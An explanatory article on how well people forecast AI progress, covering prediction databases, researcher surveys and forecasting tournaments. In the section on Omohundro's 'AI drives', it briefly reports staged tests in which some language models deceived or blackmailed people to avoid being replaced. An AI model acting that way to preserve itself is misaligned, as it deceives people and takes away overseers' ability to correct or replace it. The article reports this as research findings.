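| the task repeats | the task is unique | Bad: AGI will arrive for the first time only once |
| they get feedback | they get none | Bad for the arrival of AGI, better for smaller milestones |
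| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective judgement | Mixed: test scores are objective, but deciding which score amounts to AGI is not |
| they can split the problem into parts | they can't | Fairly good: forecasters can treat computing power, methods and adoption separately |
| they have tools to help them decide | such tools are rare | Mixed: forecasters now have computer models, but the models rely on disputed assumptions |

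In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala thought that only the tolerance of errors clearly favoured AI forecasters. They considered the lack of feedback especially damaging. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether a forecast was right, but someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in twenty years may never find out.

Forecasters can do better by splitting up the problem, making short-term predictions that someone can check, or writing down their reasoning as a model and using the model's answer instead of their own. Computer chess shows how much this can help. In 1989 David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. As Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI recounted in 2013, one of the 43 gave the right year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, 28 guessed too late, and one said it would never happen. But chess programs had been improving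 steadily for two decades, and forecasters who extended that trend got almost exactly the right answer.

Chess was unusually well suited to forecasting because players have ratings and everyone agreed on what counted as winning, whereas AGI has no single rating to extrapolate.

### Hard work and new ideas

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish goals that mainly need work and money, which they call "grind", from goals that need "insight", meaning new and unexpected ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games, for example, often come out late but seldom absurdly late, even though making one takes a lot of creative work. Insight is much harder to predict because no one knows what the missing idea is.

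Many forecasts assume that building AI requires only steady work and, like Bostrom's 1998 calculation, base its arrival date on when computers will match the brain's computing power. Such forecasts are only as reliable as the argument that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many predictors never made that argument.

Their example of an unpredictable insight was the Riemann hypothesis. Given the problem's age, they thought a proof was probably not imminent and that any predicted date would need a very wide margin of error. In the early 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that all of them would probably see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof of a result about powers involving √2. Muehlhauser noted that the √2 result was proved within a few years and Fermat's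 last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, so the three proofs came in the reverse of the order Hilbert predicted.

The proof came sooner than leading mathematicians expected. In October OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. As recently as March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the full proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, according to Understanding AI.

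These results also make the distinction between grind and insight less clear. Keating said the proof of the weaker version combined many ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. If AI can search through such combinations on a large scale, computing power can produce some of what used to look like insight, and forecasts based on computing power would be more useful than they were in 2012. But Keating's first impression of the full proof was that it used something completely different, so searching through combinations of existing ideas may not be enough for the hardest problems.

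### The spreadsheet error

Theory suggested that AI experts would have no special skill at predicting dates, and the data seemed to confirm this. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts" and found almost identical patterns. The 2014 paper reported the same result, with standard deviations of 26 years for expert predictions and 27 for non-expert predictions.

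Katja Grace of AI Impacts then noticed that the public database had no column recording who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the problem to a column about how each person had arrived at a prediction, which had "expert authority" as one of its eight possible entries. This label seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition, or that someone else had relied on experts. It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread the column.

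An AI researcher who gave a reasoned argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups, as did I. J. Good. The journalist Brad Darrach was among the "experts", while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Grace found only about ten entries obviously in the wrong group for this reason, so the two labels overlapped a good deal. Still, the comparison could not show whether expertise made a difference.

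Armstrong responded by dividing the predictors according to their work.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median predicted year of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for people who are neither AI researchers nor futurists. The groups are small, and the last has only six people.

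A difference of opinion between AGI researchers and other people doesn't prove that the researchers know more. They may have better information, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to become AGI researchers. People with something exciting to announce are also more likely to make public predictions. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than public predictions did.

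So the claim that experts and laypeople make the same predictions no longer holds. The negative result about lifetimes still does, as does the wide disagreement, which doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. The cluster around twenty years is strong only among AGI researchers and futurists, modest among other AI researchers and absent among everyone else. The reasons for expecting poor forecasts also still hold, since they came from research on other professions, but they justify wide margins of error, not ignoring experts altogether.

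### A scheme for sorting predictions

Dates are only one kind of prediction. Armstrong and colleagues count any claim about future AI that events could prove wrong, and sort these claims into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes say when something will happen. In 1950, for instance, Alan Turing predicted how well machines would do at imitating people in conversation by 2000.
- Scenarios say what will follow if certain conditions hold, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI is cheap to copy and run. (The word is narrower here than in its usual sense of a detailed story.)
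- Plans say that a particular method will work, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it.
- "Issues and metastatements" are claims about an approach or the whole field, including the claim that AI is impossible.

They also distinguish six ways of supporting a prediction. A causal model predicts a result from its causes, while a non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. Taking the "outside view" means grouping a case with similar past cases and predicting the same result. The other three are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

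Trends are hard to test because they come without an explanation. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether a trend would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They applied this test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who used the timing of past upheavals such as farming and industry to predict the next one. The model did poorly because a different climate or less European coal could easily have shifted those dates. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, did much better because the researchers found it hard to imagine a modern market economy in which computing had not followed a similar curve.

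### Five famous predictions

Armstrong and colleagues applied these tools to five well-known cases. They concluded that every predictor had been overconfident and that models did better than expert intuition. The evidence for overconfidence is stronger. Five hand-picked cases can't show that models are better in general, and only one of the five had a track record that anyone could score.

**The Dartmouth proposal (1955)** was a plan that relied on expert judgement and the outside view. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men study artificial intelligence for two months in the summer of 1956. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these goals.

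Armstrong and colleagues thought the Dartmouth prediction was the most credible AI prediction anyone could have made at the time, even though it was badly wrong. The organisers included leading computer designers and the founder of information theory, and they had a record of solving hard problems by breaking them down. Computers could already do calculations that had required skilled people, and nobody yet knew that understanding an ordinary sentence would be much harder. One warning sign was how little memory the machines had. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected it to think had to assume that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary.

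The paper said in 2014 that all the tasks remained unfinished. In 2026 AI systems write fluently, prove famous theorems and help to develop their successors, so the goals now look sensible, though the schedule looks about seventy years too short. The method looks less prescient. The organisers hoped to describe each feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it, but today's systems learn from enormous amounts of data, and their developers often can't explain how a system reaches an answer.

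**Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and AI* (1965)** compared AI research to alchemy. Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, argued from philosophy and the outside view. He saw a repeating pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He also pointed out that language is ambiguous, that people depend on context, and that they recognise objects without following conscious rules.

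Armstrong and colleagues judged Dreyfus remarkably perceptive, often for the right reasons. They also thought a sensible reader in 1965 would have believed the computer scientists instead, which shows how hard it is to pick the best forecaster in advance. But Dreyfus went too far when he suggested that digital computers might be near their limit and that real intelligence would need some other kind of machine.

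That mistake looks much larger now, since digital computers do nearly everything he thought they couldn't. The pattern of disappointment he described would have misled anyone who relied on it over the past decade. His criticism of explicit rules has held up better, because the methods that succeeded learn from examples and context. His doubts about moving from formal problems to everyday life also still have some merit. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

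**John Searle's Chinese room (1980)** is a thought experiment that Armstrong and colleagues classed as a metastatement and a scenario. Searle imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either, however well it performs.

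This puts no limit on what AI can do, so it seems to predict nothing. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from the ideas behind it:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning might help people to design better AI.
- The AI of Searle's day, which manipulated symbols with labels like "red" and "block", would fail because the labels gave it no real grasp of the world.
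- Projects using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than projects that copied the mind's functions in software.

They counted the first two as correct, because researchers had moved away from symbolic AI, and thought it too early to judge the third. In 2026 the prediction about symbolic AI looks right, but the one about philosophy looks doubtful, because progress has come mainly from more data, more computing power and better training methods. The prediction about brain-like components looks wrong. The leading systems use artificial neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain but are still programs running on ordinary digital chips, the kind of thing Searle had in mind. This doesn't affect Searle's own claim, because no improvement in performance could refute it.

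**Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999)** made timeline and scenario predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues split those for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. They still counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 judgements, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". The volunteers could not classify the other 11%.

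Armstrong and colleagues considered a score of 42% impressive for ten-year predictions, many of them quite specific. In a separate, less careful assessment, online volunteers rated 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil rated himself far more generously, at 102 out of 108 in one case and 127 out of 147 in another. He didn't seem to learn from his mistakes, so Armstrong and colleagues trusted his method of extending computing trends more than his personal judgement. They rejected his broader "Law of Accelerating Returns", with which he tried to explain biological evolution as well as technology, because a few different meteor impacts could have changed the timing of evolution by millions of years.

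Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 support this split verdict. He expected computers to pass the Turing test routinely by then, which the website Boys Who Cried AI lists as a failure. But within a few years chatbots were holding fluent conversations with huge numbers of people, so he was right about the direction but too early on the date. His prediction that a computer would pass the test by 2029 looks much safer now than it did in 2014. The same is true of a prediction that Armstrong and colleagues drew from the book's fictional dialogues, that people would come to see feelings in machines quite unlike themselves.

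**Steve Omohundro's "AI drives" (2008)** was a metastatement about how advanced AI would behave, supported by philosophical argument and expert judgement. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and prevent changes to its goal. Even a chess computer would have these reasons, because it can't win games if someone switches it off.

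Armstrong and colleagues thought it almost certain that an AI could develop such drives, but they thought more assumptions were needed to show that it probably would. People are intelligent, yet many don't pursue power or try to become more rational. Omohundro also relied on a theorem that agents who don't consistently maximise something can be exploited. But people manage fairly well without being perfectly consistent, and an AI might too, especially if it had little competition. Armstrong and colleagues recommended treating the argument as a simplified model, much as economists use supply and demand curves, and asking how a real AI design would differ from it.

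The distinction has held up well. In staged tests, some language models have deceived or blackmailed people to avoid being replaced, which supports the claim that such behaviour can arise without anyone programming it. But researchers designed the tests to provoke this behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Omohundro's argument also didn't account for how today's models are trained. Unlike his chess computer, they learn from human writing before developers train them to pursue particular tasks, so self-protective behaviour could come from imitating people as well as from reasoning about a goal.

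## Surveys of AI researchers

The 95 predictions came from people who chose to make them publicly. Survey organisers ask the same question of everyone in a defined group, including people who would never have volunteered a date, and can ask it again later to see whether opinion has changed. Most of the large surveys of AI researchers belong to a series that began at the Future of Humanity Institute and continued at AI Impacts.

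### Six surveys, 2011 to 2023

Many researchers once doubted that human-level AI would ever come. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth project, the organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 respondents, 50 said in more than fifty years and 50 said never. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) later printed some of them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

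Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran the institute's first survey in 2011, on paper, among attendees of its Winter Intelligence Conference. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups online: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. They coined the term HLMI because existing terms such as AGI were associated with particular groups and opinions.

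*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that used a new sample and a much more demanding definition of HLMI. The survey went to every researcher who had published at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of a similar group, with a looser definition. AI Impacts returned to the 2016 wording for its 2022 and 2023 surveys, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports both.

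| Run in | Who was asked | Answers (response rate) | What they had to date | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 (historical) | People at one conference | 35 (41%) | "Human-level machine intelligence" | – | 2050 |
| 2012–13 (historical) | The four groups above | 170 (31%) | A machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 2022 | 2040 |
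| 2016 (historical) | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2019 (historical) | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 (20%), with 296 usable forecasts | Machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks | – | 2060 |
| 2022 (historical) | Half the authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | As in 2016 | 2029 | 2060 |
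| 2023 (latest published) | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2016 | 2027 | 2047 |

The table has two gaps because Müller and Bostrom quote only the 50% date from the 2011 survey, and Zhang and colleagues' headline result is also a 50% date. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

The jump from 2040 to 2061 between the second and third surveys is weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic, because the later definition was much stricter. The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 are easier to compare. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* shows only small clarifications to the definition: respondents should ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and should consider what is feasible even if nobody adopts it.

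On that definition, the date by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The wider sample in 2023 doesn't explain the change, since authors from the two original conferences and the four new venues gave almost the same date.

### How three answers become a curve

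In the AI Impacts surveys, each person gave three points rather than a full probability curve, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the organisers combined thousands of these answers into one forecast.

The organisers first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers, its shape and its scale, determine its path. The organisers chose the two numbers that minimised the total of the squared gaps between the curve and the three points. They then averaged everyone's curves, year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

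Both steps add something that respondents didn't say. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a case in which a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The gamma curve also assumes that the event will happen eventually. In 2023 the organisers recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years. Müller and Bostrom had left such answers out of their averages, although 28 of their 170 respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 90%.

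Adamczewski found that the choice of curve makes little difference to the result, but the averaging matters a great deal. Suppose five researchers' curves give the following chances of HLMI by 2045: 2%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 95%. The mean is 38%, which is far from what any of them believes, and the median is 10%. A few confident researchers can therefore shift the average curve, with optimists raising its early part and sceptics lowering its later part.

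The effect on real data can be large. In the 2016 survey, the published forecast for when AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games was 2025. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same answers by taking the median of the curves' shapes and scales, and got late 2033.

Adamczewski preferred the median, though with very low confidence, and combined the answers about HLMI with those about the automation of all occupations. He summarized the 2023 survey as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also recommended showing how much the respondents disagreed, which a single headline year such as 2047 hides. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

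### The same question in different words

Half of the respondents received probabilities and had to supply the years. The other half received years and had to supply the probabilities. Someone with a settled opinion would give matching answers either way, but the two groups differed widely. These are Adamczewski's figures for the median answers in 2023, before any curve-fitting:

| | Asked for a year | Asked for a probability |
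|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% chance within 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | 50% chance within 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

After fitting and averaging, the forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years among respondents who supplied years, and within 34 years among those who supplied probabilities. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so the organisers combine the two.

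The difference between the rows is even larger. "Full automation of labour" means that for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the surgeon's job. Full automation should therefore be feasible by the time HLMI arrives, or very soon after. Yet in the 2023 forecast, the even-chance dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

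Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ by 69 years. People who received the question about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think about the hardest cases. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but fear of disruption seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. People may also think of a list of separate skills when they read "every task", and of whole people with responsibilities when they read "every occupation".

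The 2016 answers contain an odder version of the same contradiction. They imply that machines will be able to do all the work of AI research decades before they can replace an AI researcher. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 45 years, but of doing an AI researcher's job only after 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied.

Adamczewski found that the earlier HLMI dates have received far more publicity than the later dates for full automation. A reader who knows only the HLMI date of 2047 has seen the earlier and more dramatic of two answers to nearly the same question.

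### Predictions that can now be scored

The surveys also covered narrower milestones, some of which have been reached. These forecasts are hard to score because respondents usually estimated when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. If a task has been done, it was feasible by then, but a task that has not been done may also be feasible, since perhaps nobody tried.

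| Milestone | Survey | Year of an even chance | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best people | 2016 | 2019 | Late: nobody had done it by the start of 2022 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | Slightly early: the program Pluribus beat top players in July 2019 |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2016 | 2025 | Five years early: DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark in March 2020 |
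| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early: chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Build a website that takes payments, working from a specification | 2023 | 2028 at the latest | Early: AI agents had built a prototype operating system, a much larger job |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | After 2047 | More than twenty years early: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026 |

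Six selected examples can't establish how well calibrated the respondents were. Zhang and colleagues checked the 2016 milestones they had reused more systematically. The forecasts implied that about four of these milestones would be reached by January 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven. Two were reached, so the respondents looked slightly too optimistic at that point, though the difference could be due to chance.

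Since then the large errors have been in the other direction, and they are concentrated in mathematics. The 2016 respondents gave an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, by 2050. They put routine, independent production of theorems for top journals at about 2060. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could solve a famous open problem, and the problem took three years. (The wording of that milestone requires a solution "without more input from humans", and a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, so a strict judge might wait for another case.)

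Physical tasks, by contrast, have taken longer than forecast. The 2016 forecast was a 50% chance that robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee by early 2022, but no robot could do so by then. People seem to have expected AI to master tasks in order of how hard humans find them, with folding laundry coming long before proving theorems.

Respondents were no better at predicting which methods would matter. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI and let people choose several. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Fewer chose the main ingredients of today's leading systems: artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%).

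The 2023 survey gave future dates even for milestones that AI had already reached. The organisers kept those tasks in the questionnaire and fitted the answers with a gamma curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey. Poker, for example, got a future date, although Pluribus had beaten professional players four years earlier. This makes progress look slower than it was and complicates comparisons with the 2016 survey, in which 15 of the 18 comparable milestones had earlier dates.

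Respondents to the 2012–13 and 2016 surveys gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022 and 2025, respectively. Those dates have also passed without HLMI, but this is very weak evidence against the forecasts, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

### Who answers, and how much they know

About five in six of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the results represent only the respondents.

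The risk of selection bias was greatest in the early surveys. In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, 65% of the people from the AGI conferences replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. The AGI participants had attended an event that Müller and Bostrom helped to organise, and they were committed to the idea that researchers should pursue general AI. They supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Their median date was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the most cited authors' median was 2050.

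Later organisers tried harder to avoid this. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part. Grace and colleagues then used public information to compare people who had replied with people who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People from Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than the others, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Citations and length of career made no clear difference to the dates.

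Two people with similar careers may hold different opinions, which comparing their public profiles can't reveal. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a quick way to explain why, and only 12 used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

Better evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the 2023 sample is that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. But this also means that most of the experts surveyed were giving their opinion on something they had not studied closely, in a survey that took a median of 16 minutes.

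Research on expert judgement gives reasons to doubt that knowing how to build AI systems makes someone good at predicting when the field will reach a distant goal, and Sarma and colleagues point out that no researcher can have a track record on AGI. The survey answers give further reason for doubt. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Researchers in both groups publish at the same conferences and read the same papers, so something other than technical knowledge must account for much of the difference.

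Individual opinions may be unstable too. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers 49 people gave in 2016 with their answers three years later. The group's date for a 50% probability of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small to rule out random variation.

Averaging helps when people make independent mistakes, since some guess too early and others too late, but it doesn't correct a mistake they share. If a question's wording pushes everyone towards later dates, surveying 2,778 people only measures the distorted answer more precisely. The narrow confidence band around the 2023 curve therefore shows how precisely the organisers know the average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

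Surveying a different group can also produce a very different date. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for HLMI among people who took part in its 2025 forecasting exercise. Some of the gap from the AI Impacts result arises because this definition of HLMI covers only cognitive tasks. The participants also answered later than the AI Impacts respondents. They had been about right on 2025 benchmark scores, and the average conference author has no such record, but one year of benchmark scores is much easier to predict than HLMI.

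### Recording what a field believes

The organisers don't claim that the dates are reliable. AI Impacts gives two other reasons for surveying researchers. The first is to check the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, which could reasonably have reassured the public if it were true. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. These answers refute the claim whether or not the probabilities are accurate. The second reason is that governments have to guess anyway, and the estimates of many informed people may be better than those of the official who has to decide.

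The first argument is stronger, but it isn't clear that someone who says 20 years or 40, depending on how the question is phrased, has any belief about the date. The statement "AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047" implies a settled view that many of them probably don't have.

The answers about risk are more consistent. In 2023, AI Impacts used four different wordings to ask how likely AI was to cause human extinction or another permanent disaster, and the median answers were 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result can't be explained by worried specialists replying in greater numbers. Some respondents wrote that they had disasters other than extinction in mind, so the figures are not estimates of extinction alone.

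Changes over time are also informative, as long as the wording stays the same. A bias that adds twenty years to every answer in both 2022 and 2023 doesn't affect the difference between the two years' results, so the thirteen-year shift is better evidence about opinion than either date. The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority also rose, from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

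## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Surveys of AI researchers rarely show which respondents are good at predicting. Forecasting tournaments do, because participants give probabilities for many events and build up a track record as the questions resolve and the organisers score their answers. Most superforecasters earned that title in a geopolitical tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, held in the early 2010s. Each year, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the title to the most accurate 2%. A 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times.

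### How a tournament scores forecasts

Many tournaments use the Brier score or a variant of it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A forecaster who had given this a 2.3% chance would score (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, while forecasts of 8.6% and 50% would score 0.84 and 0.25. If AI had fallen short, the same three forecasts would have scored 0.0005, 0.007 and 0.25.

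Squaring the gap gives people a reason to report what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely but says 90% to look decisive. Their expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 expected from saying 70%. In general, someone who believes p and reports q can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p.

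Scores on different questions are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others. Organisers therefore compare forecasters who answered the same questions, or adjust the scores for difficulty. Some also reward accurate forecasts made early. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, gives the most points to entrants whose forecasts are closest to the truth for longest.

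None of this works for a question about 2100, because nobody can wait for the answer. Organisers can instead reward people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say, hoping that the easiest way to do that is to think hard about the question itself.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about these risks could persuade one another, and whether good forecasters of the near future held different views about the distant future.

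The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, they showed each team another team's forecasts and written reasoning. They rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

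Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts about AI. The organisers reported in 2023 that the median AI expert's final forecast was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.1%.

One possible explanation was that the participants had not argued for long enough. The institute later recruited a smaller group who were either sceptical or concerned about AI risk, and each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't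 explain much of the disagreement.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
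| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. But the four test results are closely related, because language models that improve faster than expected are likely to beat expectations on all four. The misses are therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

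The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

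Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The questions suited these rules because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it was also more accurate than assuming no change, but it was not more accurate than extending the trend.

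Most importantly, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

The tournament produced two very different estimates of extinction risk, 0.38% and 3%, and no way to choose between them. A government would want to know which group has the better record, but accurate forecasters did not lean toward either estimate.

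Short-run skill may still be relevant. There were only 38 questions, and accuracy varied so little that any link with long-run views would be hard to detect. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started a project that repeatedly asks the same people about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen as the kind of people policymakers would consult. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute plans to survey participants about once a month for three years.

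The panel avoids some weaknesses of one-off surveys. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 16 minutes for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and they explained their answers in writing. For many quantities they gave a low, a middle and a high forecast, which lets the researchers separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Each accounted for about half of the total variation, and a median doesn't show the disagreement. In the first results, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

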